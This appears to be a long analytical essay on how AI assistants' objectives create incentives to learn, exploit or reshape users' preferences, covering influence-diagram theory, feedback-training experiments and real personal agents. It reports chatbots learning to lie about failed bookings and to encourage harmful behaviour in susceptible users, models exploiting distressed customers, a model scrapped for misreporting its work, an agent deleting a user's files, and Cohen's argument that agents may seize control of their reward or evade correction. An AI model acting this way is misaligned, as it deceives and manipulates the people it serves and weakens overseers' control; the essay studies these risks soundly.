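$$\text{preferences} \to \text{utility}$$

"Preferences" here means what Harriet wanted before Robbie did anything. These preferences lead to feedback, such as a complaint about last year's bill. The arrow from feedback to decision means Robbie sees the complaint before it decides. The outcome is the room Harriet gets, and the utility depends on how well that room suits what she originally wanted.

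Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove which incentives such a graph allows when there is a single decision. Their test for value of information applies to any fact $X$ that the decision can't affect. Draw an extra arrow from $X$ to the decision $D$, as if the agent could see it. The graph allows $X$ to be valuable if and only if $X$ is still connected to a utility $U$ that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent sees:

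$$X \not\perp U \mid D,\ \text{other observations}$$

Two things are connected if information can flow along some path between them. If one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, knowing the second closes the path between the other two. Knowing a common cause also closes the path between its two effects, but knowing a common effect opens the path between its two causes. For example, if you know the lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained tells you the sprinkler was probably on.

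Harriet's preferences directly affect the utility, so Robbie has a reason to learn them. Her complaint is useful to Robbie because it gives information about those preferences. If Robbie already knew her preferences exactly, it would gain nothing from the complaint.

An *instrumental control incentive* is an incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises the agent's utility. To define it, Everitt and colleagues imagine that $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the actual decision and its other effects stay the same. They write the resulting utility as $U_{X_d}$. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

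$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

In the graph, a control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to the utility. In Robbie's diagram, one such path goes through the outcome, as it should. No such path goes through what Harriet wanted beforehand, so Robbie has a reason to learn those preferences but no reason to change them.

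If a graph fails a test, it rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are, but passing shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, not how strong it would be. Everitt and colleagues also point out that designers have to know the causal relationships, and that these diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. Robbie can also change Harriet's taste as a side effect, even without a control incentive. After ten grand hotels, she may find plain ones depressing.

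An agent may also have no way to get what would benefit it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned at once but cannot make that happen. Similarly, a pilot with a broken altimeter would gain from knowing the altitude. The value-of-information test therefore identifies facts that an agent could use if it got access to them.

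Hiding one fact can make another more useful. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects grades only through the applicant's high school, so knowing race doesn't improve the predictions if the model already has the school. If the university hides the school, race becomes useful. In the same way, Harriet's postcode may become more useful to an assistant that can no longer see her salary.

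### Goals that count what people want later

Suppose Robbie's score instead depends on how much Harriet likes the room when she checks out. The diagram gains a new item, her later attitudes, which depend partly on her earlier preferences and partly on what Robbie does:

$$\text{preferences} \to \text{later attitudes} \to \text{utility}$$
$$\text{decision} \to \text{later attitudes} \to \text{utility}$$

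Robbie still has a reason to learn her preferences, because they help predict her later attitudes. But its decision can now affect the utility through those attitudes, so it may also have a reason to change them.

Suppose Harriet is equally likely to love comfort (+60) or hate spending (−40), and Robbie can find out which. It books the room only if she loves comfort, so its expected score is 30. Now suppose that showing her hotel photographs for a week has a 50% chance of making her love comfort if she hates spending. If Robbie's goal counts her original preferences, the photographs don't help, because booking the room for a Harriet who originally hated spending still scores −40, even if she now wants it. If the goal counts her later preferences, the photographs raise the expected score from 30 to 45.

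Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system may do better by showing posts that stir them up. (Designers can break this path by scoring clicks predicted for the user's original opinions, one of several ways to restrict an agent's incentives.)

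But counting only earlier preferences ignores the changes of mind that people have for good reasons. If Harriet stays in a quiet country inn and discovers that she loves it, an agent that counts only last year's preferences will keep booking hotels in the city centre. Her new taste should count, but an agent that counts every new taste has an incentive to create the ones that are easiest to satisfy. The designer has to separate changes that she would endorse from changes that the agent caused to raise its own score, which is difficult.

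### Approval makes mistakes worth knowing

An approval-based objective counts one particular later attitude, the judgement that the overseer expresses. That judgement depends on what she notices as well as on what she wants, so her errors have a path of their own to the agent's score:

$$\text{errors and blind spots} \to \text{approval} \to \text{utility}$$

Suppose Harriet rates each booking on the day Robbie makes it, and Robbie scores 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. There is an 80% chance that she will approve of a plain, quiet hotel. She will approve of a handsome hotel above a nightclub if she looks only at the photographs, but not if she also reads the reviews. Robbie thinks she is equally likely to do either, so it does best to book the quiet hotel, for an expected score of 0.8. If Robbie could find out beforehand whether she reads reviews, it would book the nightclub hotel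 whenever she doesn't, and its expected score would be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Knowing her habit is therefore worth 0.1 to Robbie if it wants her approval. The knowledge would be worth nothing if Robbie wanted her to sleep well, because it would book the quiet hotel either way.

An agent that cares about its overseer's original preferences can also gain from learning about her mistakes. Robbie sees feedback that depends on both, so knowing more about her mistakes helps it infer her preferences. If Robbie knows that she complains about everything when she is tired, it can give less weight to a complaint she wrote at midnight. This helps an agent that serves her preferences understand her better, but an agent that seeks her approval can use the same knowledge to get a good rating for a bad room.

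### Learning irrationalities along with values

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that the second kind of use makes such knowledge dangerous. They treat a person's behaviour, $\pi$, as the product of her preferences, $R$, and her "planner", $p$, which is the more or less rational way she turns preferences into actions. Preferences and planner together determine behaviour, but behaviour doesn't determine them. Someone who keeps booking expensive rooms may love comfort or may be unable to resist a good photograph. In terms of entropy, the measure of uncertainty used for choosing questions,

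$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

An agent that only watches behaviour needs extra assumptions, for example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad. It would also help to know how the person's actions depart from their preferences, because in Gorman and Armstrong's account, preferences can be inferred from behaviour together with the planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. But the agent would then also know the person's weaknesses.

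To compare the dangers, they simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The user has matching tastes and weaknesses. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the video and the user's irrationalities, the chance that the user watches to the end is

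$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

The user's own benefit, compared with doing something else, is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$. It depends only on preferences, so the two formulas can rank videos differently. The user has a 58% chance of finishing a video with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.5$, and gains 5 from it. The recommender instead chooses a video with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$, which the user has a 78% chance of finishing but loses 5 from.

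In simulations of 150 users, a recommender given both their preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos on average, and left them worse off by about 2.4. One given only their preferences did less harm at first, and one given only their irrationalities did more. Both learned from what users watched, so they gradually came to behave like the fully informed recommender. Gorman and Armstrong also ran a fully informed recommender that always chose the video the user would most prefer. Users finished only about 46% of its videos but were better off by about 3.

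They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. This result is partly built into the model, in which satisfying a preference helps the user and exploiting a weakness never does. Comparing the two fully informed recommenders seems more informative. Both had the same knowledge, so the difference between a gain of 3 and a loss of 2.4 came entirely from their goals.

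A recommender with the wrong goal did less damage before it learned people's weaknesses by watching them. Gorman and Armstrong add that an algorithm may hold data for a long time before it can interpret them, and then suddenly gain a lot of power. Old records are therefore a risk even if the present assistant doesn't use them. They advise having AI learn values directly instead of first learning people's biases and then inferring values from behaviour. This is hard because, as they acknowledge, people often don't state what they really want.

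### Models trained on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on the approval or disapproval of simulated users.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft, and some gave positive feedback when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the description of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible, but the result also held without that hint.

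In another setting, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The models that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

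Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they designed the feedback so that harmful replies would sometimes be rewarded. Their models also didn't search for private information, since the clues were already in the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can teach a model to use the information it has about people, but not that such a model will seek more. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually has no information about the individual paid annotators who judge its work. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't tailor them to one person.

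Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when a model can't tell which users want what. They trained a small model to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

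Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the at-fault posters, and training without validation-seekers left this almost unchanged. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users raised the figure by three to four points. The model could still tell good cases from bad as well as before, but it sided more readily with everyone. Asking the model for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. In the runs where validation-seekers made up a quarter or half of the users, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't.

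When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's goal during training, the model behaved much more like Williams's model. It sided with at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than it had before training. Hiding the users' goals had therefore prevented the most extreme treatment of validation-seekers, but had left people who wanted the truth worse off. The model was still under pressure to please users when it didn't know their individual goals, because its reward still came from their reactions. This experiment also used simulated users, and mostly one model.

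In both experiments the training signal shaped what the model pursued, but a company can also give a model a goal through instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first found which of two options each model recommended when it had no commercial goal, then told it to promote the other one. In their opening example, an airline customer who is short of money has to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

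Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. Jiang and colleagues compared each such customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was no problem. Across the nine open-source models, a plainly stated sales goal increased the exploitation of distressed customers by 6.7 percentage points more than that of calm ones. For customers with money trouble, the difference was 10.4 points. The models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know it well, and having nobody to ask made no difference. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instruction, so following such goals isn't inevitable. Here the incentive came from the business that deployed the assistant, and the customers had disclosed the facts themselves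 to get advice.

### Interference by an assistant that shares the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the assistant's score depends on what the person wants rather than on the feedback she gives. An example in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, supports this claim. An assistant tries to install software on a remote computer and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. If the assistant leaves error logging off, she can't tell whether the installation worked, so her best choice is not to run the experiment. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore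 reveals its failures, whereas Williams's booking chatbot learned to hide its own.

But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the user's goal can have reasons to give her a less informative view, even when it could give her a more informative one without sacrificing anything else. They call this observation interference and identify three reasons for it.

Suppose a user wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software. If it can't tell her, it does best by removing the incompatible versions from her list. This interference leaves her with less information than she could have had, unless she knows how the assistant chooses what to remove and can therefore infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible.

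A user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, one made by AMD and one by Intel. She has a weak preference between the brands and a strong one between ordinary processors and graphics processors. The assistant will later have to choose between those two types for her, but if she picks the brand she likes now, her choice won't show which type she prefers. To find out, the assistant makes one of the computers look as if it has a graphics processor and watches which one she picks. Robbie could do the same by labelling a plain hotel as luxurious.

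A diagram with two decisions explains how this can happen although the goal gives no reason to change her preferences:

$$\text{first decision} \to \text{feedback} \to \text{second decision} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{utility}$$

If we treat the agent's second decision as a fixed part of the world, its first decision affects the utility through the overseer's feedback. The agent then has a reason to influence what she reveals, even if it has no reason to influence what she wants.

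**The user makes mistakes.** She has to choose between two settings for a command. The right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the wrong one is worth 0. A long manual would tell her which is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary would tell her only which is right. Under the usual model of human error, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, she makes many mistakes when the right setting is worth only 1, and her average score is about 3.86. With the summary, she values the right setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7, and her average score is about 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

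In a simulation with five products, the assistant did best by hiding as many as it could from a user who chose almost at random, which in effect made the choice for her. As the user became more rational, hiding products destroyed more of the information that only she had. The incentive to hide products can exist even when neither the assistant nor the user knows anything the other doesn't, so better communication won't necessarily remove it.

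Communication does remove the other two. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, it no longer needs to edit her list. It also doesn't need to disguise a computer to learn what she prefers if she can tell it directly. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough in the second case, because only the user knows her preference. She could in principle signal it through her choice of brand, but only if the two had agreed on a code that she would follow even when she wanted a different brand.

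Emmons and colleagues warn that communication in practice takes people time and effort, and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. This burden can lead Robbie to read Harriet's messages instead of asking her, and it can also lead Robbie to arrange what she sees. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes and letting them override it. Either would help Harriet, who might forgive Robbie for hiding ten bad hotels but would probably object if it invented one.

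### Mistaking the message for what it means

In an assistance game, the assistant knows that Harriet's reactions are evidence about her preferences. An agent that has to work out what its feedback is about might reach a different conclusion. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent of this kind. If people send it a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the satisfaction and the reward always arrive together. The agent then has an incentive to take control of the reward.

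Michael Cohen illustrates this in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera sends the number to an AI whose job is to increase it. The AI's goal might be to improve the world or to increase the number that reaches its program through the camera. If its goal is the number it receives, it can succeed by interfering with the camera, so it has a reason to test whether that works. An assistant that learns from hearing "perfect, that's great" could similarly aim to control what its microphone picks up.

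One objection is that reward only selects how an agent behaves during training, so the agent need not want reward or even know that it exists. Cohen answered that an agent that has to discover its task as it goes, such as one facing a series of unfamiliar video games, must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. A personal assistant with a new user also has to discover its task. The argument concerns agents advanced enough to form and test theories about where their feedback comes from. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did not need such theories, because they learned by trying slightly different replies and repeating those that users liked.

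Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behaviour in place of a reward and from which assistance games developed. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that this approach has generally the same problem. The agent might decide that people acted to do good, or that they acted to have human-like actions recorded in the machine. If it adopts the second theory, it has a reason to seize the machine and make sure such actions keep being recorded. Cohen added that an agent might more plausibly dismiss this theory from the start than the equivalent theory about reward.

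An assistance game rules out the second theory by definition, because $\theta$ stands for Harriet's preferences and her actions are only evidence about them. Cohen's argument therefore doesn't apply to the mathematical game as long as those preferences don't change. But a machine built to play the game is safe only if it has learned that its goal is what Harriet wants, rather than some record of what she does. If it has learned to pursue the record, knowing her well helps it produce that record. Such a machine could also use what it knows about its overseers to stop them from correcting it.

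### Does privacy protect people from manipulation?

One can know a great deal about a person without trying to manipulate her, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean influencing her in ways that bypass her rational agency. Harriet's doctor and her oldest friend both know her weaknesses, and she is better off for it. The results above partly support this distinction. A goal that counts Harriet's original preferences gives Robbie a reason to observe them but no reason to change them, and Gorman and Armstrong's best recommender knew everything about its users.

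However, a goal is easier to change than a person's weaknesses. In Jiang's experiment, one sentence in instructions the customer never saw turned the same fact from a reason to recommend the refund into a reason to recommend the voucher. New management could change the goal of an assistant that has served Harriet well for years, and its files on her would still be accurate. She can't inspect its goal, but she may have some control over what it finds out. Privacy therefore protects her against goals she doesn't know about, including ones nobody has yet given the assistant.

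Keeping Robbie from learning about Harriet protects her less when Robbie can use methods that work on almost anyone. Suppose Robbie's goal counts her later attitudes, and it already knows that she is thrifty. It can send her one message, either flattering her or warning that rooms are running out. Exactly one of these would work on her, and Robbie thinks both are equally likely. If the message works, she comes to value the room at 60. If it fails, Robbie doesn't book and scores 0. Choosing blindly scores 30 on average, and a private record showing that she panics about missing out raises that to 60. But if flattery works on 90% of people, sending it blindly already scores 54 on average, so knowing more about Harriet can add at most 6. If Robbie's goal counted her original preferences instead, the record would be worth nothing in this example.

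Evidence from real people is mixed on whether personalisation makes persuasion more effective. Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which personalised messages worked better than generic ones. They also cite work in which tailoring political messages to the person added little. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns that a model with knowledge of someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose the arguments most likely to overcome their resistance. It adds that such a system could slowly shift the person's preferences towards commercially valuable ones while appearing to serve them.

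A model's willingness to manipulate people also doesn't reliably predict whether it will succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which Jiang and colleagues cite, found this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what customers did next, so the 12 models that used customers' troubles against them may have changed fewer decisions than one would fear.

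The argument from privacy is strongest for facts that reveal a particular person's weak points, and for assistants whose goals other people can change. It is weaker for ordinary tastes, which an assistant needs to know to be useful, though tastes and weak points are hard to separate when the assistant learns both from the same behaviour. Privacy also does little to prevent pressure that works on most people, as Zhang's validation experiment showed. For example, Robbie can tell Harriet that only one room is left even if it knows nothing about her.

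## What personal AI agents collect about their users

Since September 2026, people have been able to give real assistants, much like the imaginary Robbie, access to their email. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later. Both keep working in their maker's cloud while the user is away, and both offer help before she asks. Offering help she will welcome requires information about what she wants, so these assistants are probably the closest thing in wide use to a preference-sensitive agent.

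Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days and reached Britain in November, according to Roques (2026) in *Download Muse from Meta (free) for Android, iOS and Web App*. Downloads overstate use, however. On 6 October, when downloads were just above 5 million, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) put the number of users at 4 million and linked to a report that Muse had passed 3 million weekly users. OpenAI at first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

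Users get useful help in return for their data. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo makes OpenAI's case by arguing that the rich have always had assistants who know their preferences and anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on housework, logistics and errands. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* reports that Muse, given access to the reviewer's inbox, found an important message the reviewer had missed and drafted a reply.

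### What the agents can read, and when they ask

A Muse user decides which services to connect. Roques says the data Muse needs access to includes email, calendars, payments and health data. For email, the user can let Muse read messages without letting it send them. Muse also remembers details that the user mentions only once. In Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), for example, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list for a dinner party, and recalls her friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

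A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same cloud machine and controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Muse checks with her before sending an email or buying something. It can use her passwords without seeing them. Meta also says she can inspect a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, disconnect any service, tell Muse to forget something, and opt out of Meta training its models on her interactions.

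Dots, OpenAI's work-focused AI agents, can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), the more a user works with a Dot, the more it learns about her preferences, her way of thinking and the standard of work she expects. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how a Dot helped the journalist Casey Newton with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

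*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the controls on what a Dot can do. When it does background research on its own initiative, it can use only read-only tools. Users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it, and they can watch and redirect work in progress. Only the user can change a password. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots have been able to sign in to websites through a password manager since December, and that American subscribers can approve purchases through a feature called Wallet.

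Nearly all these approvals cover what the agent does to the outside world. Once the user has connected her mailbox, the agent doesn't need new approval for each message it reads or conclusion it draws. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. It waits for approval before placing the order, but it has already gathered information about her evening to make the suggestion. Read-only tools are useful because they can't send a foolish email, but they don't address the objection of someone who doesn't want the agent reading her data.

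More requests for approval might not help much. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives said that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so by reflex. Meta therefore reserves the requests for sensitive actions and lets Muse carry out less risky tasks that the user has already authorised. That is sensible if the danger is an unwanted purchase, but it leaves Muse in the same position as the Robbie that was penalised for asking questions and not for reading.

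### What Muse writes down

Muse keeps its instructions and notes in files that users can open, and TIME analysed the instructions. Every hour, Muse updates its profiles of the user and of people the user has mentioned in chats or who appear in messages and emails it has read. The profiles cover how the user met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social circle. Every night, Muse also analyses the day's conversations with the user.

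Meta instructs Muse to infer the user's goals, including ones she has "not said out loud", and to record what sort of prompting works on her. An example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Knowing this could help to remind her to take medicine or to sell her something when she is tired. Gorman and Armstrong thought this kind of fact was more dangerous for an AI to know than a person's values.

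A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings. The spokesperson told TIME that, to be a helpful assistant, Muse remembers what matters to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that each person decides how much access it gets. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising systems or with other people's agents.

The part about "others" is the weakest in this reply. If Harriet connects her mailbox, her sister's letters about a failing marriage go into Harriet's Muse, which writes a profile of the sister based on things she told only Harriet. Her sister didn't choose to share the letters with Muse. She may not use Muse or know that Harriet does, and she has no button to inspect or correct the profile.

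Some of what Muse learns also leaves the user's machine. Its instructions describe agents on many machines teaching each other through "shared lessons", such as when nudges are most persuasive, with names and other identifying details removed. Meta responded that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's.

Even after Muse forgets a fact, the message in which the user revealed it can remain in the chat, and Meta instructs Muse not to tell her so. Meta has promised to release a version by the end of the year that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This would keep Meta's staff out, but Muse itself would still have just as much information about the user.

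Muse's instructions are evidence of what Meta wants it to do, but they don't show how good the profiles are or how many users have looked at theirs. Meta deserves credit for letting users see their profiles, since companies have reasons to hide them. According to Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing and was quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Microsoft first planned to let people see and edit the profiles in Bing's memory. Users took offence at entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so Microsoft hid the profiles, which left users unable to object to such entries, whether true or false.

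How much of this counts as surveillance depends on what users have agreed to. A user who connects her calendar so that Muse can arrange her week has agreed to let it read the calendar, but it is much less clear that she has agreed to a running estimate of her unspoken desires. She might have agreed if asked, as the volunteers who let Coco record their screens for a week did, but agreeing to connect an app is not the same as agreeing to that estimate.

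### Three explanations for the collection

There is direct evidence that Meta told Muse to profile its users. Meta wrote instructions for the agent to build profiles, update them and look for unspoken goals, and did not deny it. These instructions are enough to explain why Muse keeps a file on its users, without a theory of incentives.

Meta may have written the instructions because it stands to gain from what Muse learns about users. Muse carries no advertising, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn more when users buy more, so it could profit from knowing what they want and when they are easy to persuade. Meta can also use the queries people make to its models unless users turn this off.

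Meta's record makes people suspicious too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained in a letter that Meta had launched AI features across its apps in 2023 but disclosed only in October 2025 that it would use people's chats with them to target advertising (EPIC, 2025). The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune (2025) that the obvious next worry was a chatbot nudging people to reveal things that made them easier to target. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that after Muse appeared, many people suspected another attempt to collect personal data.

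A commercial motive isn't proof, and it is hard to separate from the wish to make a good assistant. OpenAI charges for Dots and advertises how well they get to know their users. An assistant that knows its user is easier to sell, whether the maker earns money from subscriptions, commissions or advertisements. If Muse collected facts that help only with selling, that would point to the commercial motive. The notes on nudging come closest, but they also have an innocent use.

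**Training may have encouraged the collection.** If training rewarded the model when simulated users liked the results, and the model could read private messages, versions that read more of them might have scored higher. The habit would then have grown without anyone asking for it. The theory of preference-sensitive objectives predicts this, but so far there is no public evidence that it happened with Muse or Dots. TIME's analysis can't settle the question because the instructions don't reveal what training rewarded. The instructions also make the question harder to study, since an agent that has to update its files every hour has little left to collect on its own initiative.

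Training can produce behaviour that no one asked for. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. But lying about one's work is a different fault from prying, and OpenAI built Dots on another model, GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as much better aligned.

A developer could look for the third explanation by saving copies of a model at several points in its training. The developer would give every copy the same mailbox, tools and instruction to read only what the task requires, with no order to build a profile, and then count the private messages each copy opens unnecessarily. If later copies open more, an incentive might be the cause, or training might only have made the agent more thorough about everything.

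Comparing two tasks would help separate these explanations. In one, the agent books a room that Harriet would like. In the other, it books the cheapest room within a mile of the station, so her tastes don't matter. Suppose early copies open 5 unneeded messages per hundred bookings in both tasks. If late copies open 30 in the first task and still 5 in the second, that would suggest they read messages because it helps them please her. If they open 30 in both, thoroughness is the more likely cause. As a better test, the developer could train two copies from the same starting point, rewarding one for rooms users like and the other for cheap rooms, and see whether only the first learns to open unneeded messages. AI companies could run this experiment now, and we would learn much more from it than from rereading Muse's instructions.

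### What a model can infer from ordinary text

An agent can infer private facts about its user without reading private messages. Staab, Vero and colleagues showed this for language models in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They gave models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as the writer's age, sex, income, occupation and home town. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time, judged against labels from people who had seen extra information. In one example, a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work reveals that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn that way. When a commercial tool removed personal details from the text, the models became less accurate but could still make many of the inferences.

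More recent models can also work out who the writer is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) used language models to match pseudonymous accounts that belonged to the same person, based only on what people had written. In the best case, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. A personal agent already has its user's identity, but this result matters for the "shared lessons" that Muse's agents strip of names. Although a lesson that people respond to short messages late at night identifies nobody, one that describes a particular user's job, town and family troubles might identify that user even without the name.

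Limits on collection are weaker than they look because many harmless clues can point to the same fact. Suppose Robbie starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that Harriet is pregnant, or odds of 1 to 49. It then sees five things in her bookings and shopping, such as a cancelled skiing trip and a dinner order without wine. If each is three times as likely when she is pregnant, and they are otherwise unrelated, the odds become

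$$\frac{1}{49} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{49}$$

which is a probability of about 83%. Suppose Harriet guesses which way this is going and hides one of the five. The probability is still 62%. To keep her secret, she would have to recognise every clue in advance, including ones that mean nothing to her and something to a model that has read a great deal about pregnant women.

The controls on Muse and Dots mostly cover which sources the agents can read and what actions they can take. Harriet can disconnect her health records, but her calendar still shows the clinic. She can tell Muse to forget that she is pregnant, but if it can still read the messages it inferred this from, it could infer it again that night. Register and colleagues therefore count inference, along with observing and monitoring, as a way of accessing someone's information. Data-protection law and technical limits can restrict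 inference as well as collection, but they have their own difficulties.

They also expect people to tell an agent more when dealing with it feels like a relationship. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may come to trust it, and so has more reason to confide in it than someone who uses it once for a dull task. Muse's instructions encourage this by directing it to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases, and never to refer to itself as "AI" when it talks aloud. Users offer the resulting information themselves, so it isn't surveillance, but the design makes them more likely to offer it, which gives the model more to infer from.

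### Users are overseers, but not the only ones

A Muse user is an overseer of her agent because she can instruct it, correct it and cut off its access. She is unusually exposed for an overseer, since the agent may hold her correspondence, her appointments and a list of what persuades her. She also controls only her own copy. She can stop it from reading her email, but she can't change the instructions that Meta gives to every Muse or how Muse is trained.

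Meta's developers can do both, and they can also withdraw the product, but someone else's Muse has no special access to their private lives. Evaluators have a different kind of power over a model, because their tests and ratings help decide what training rewards and whether the company releases it. A model usually has little information about evaluators as individuals, as Williams and colleagues noted of paid annotators, but it could benefit from information about which mistakes they miss.

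The evidence from Muse therefore concerns the overseers who reveal the most about themselves but have the least control over the agent. It doesn't show whether an agent would study the people who could retrain it or shut it down, though the same person can belong to both groups. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it then deleted files from her Mac. Dots work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, where colleagues discuss their plans. If an engineer at an AI company connected a Dot to the channel where her team decides how to test the next model, it could read about those tests.

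## Pricing and restricting the information an agent gathers

Designers can limit how an agent learns about Harriet's preferences without changing its goal of serving them. They can penalize the agent for gathering information, restrict what it can see or reveal, or decline to count some of its successes.

### A price on looking

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty $c$ from Robbie's score for each intrusive observation:

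$$\text{score} = U(\text{outcome}) - c \times \text{number of intrusive observations}$$

The room's value to Harriet could be anywhere from −40 to +60. If she is on a flight and can't answer, reading a record that shows whether she wants the room is worth 8 to Robbie. A penalty of 5 won't deter Robbie from reading it, because reading still leaves Robbie 3 better off. If Robbie can instead ask her at a loss of 3, and she always answers correctly, reading is worth only 3 more than asking, so any penalty above 3 makes asking the better choice.

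| Robbie's alternative to reading | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| No question possible | 8 |
| A question costing 3, always answered correctly | 3 |
| A question costing 3, answered wrongly 10% of the time | 5.6 |
| A free question, answered wrongly 10% of the time | 4.3 |

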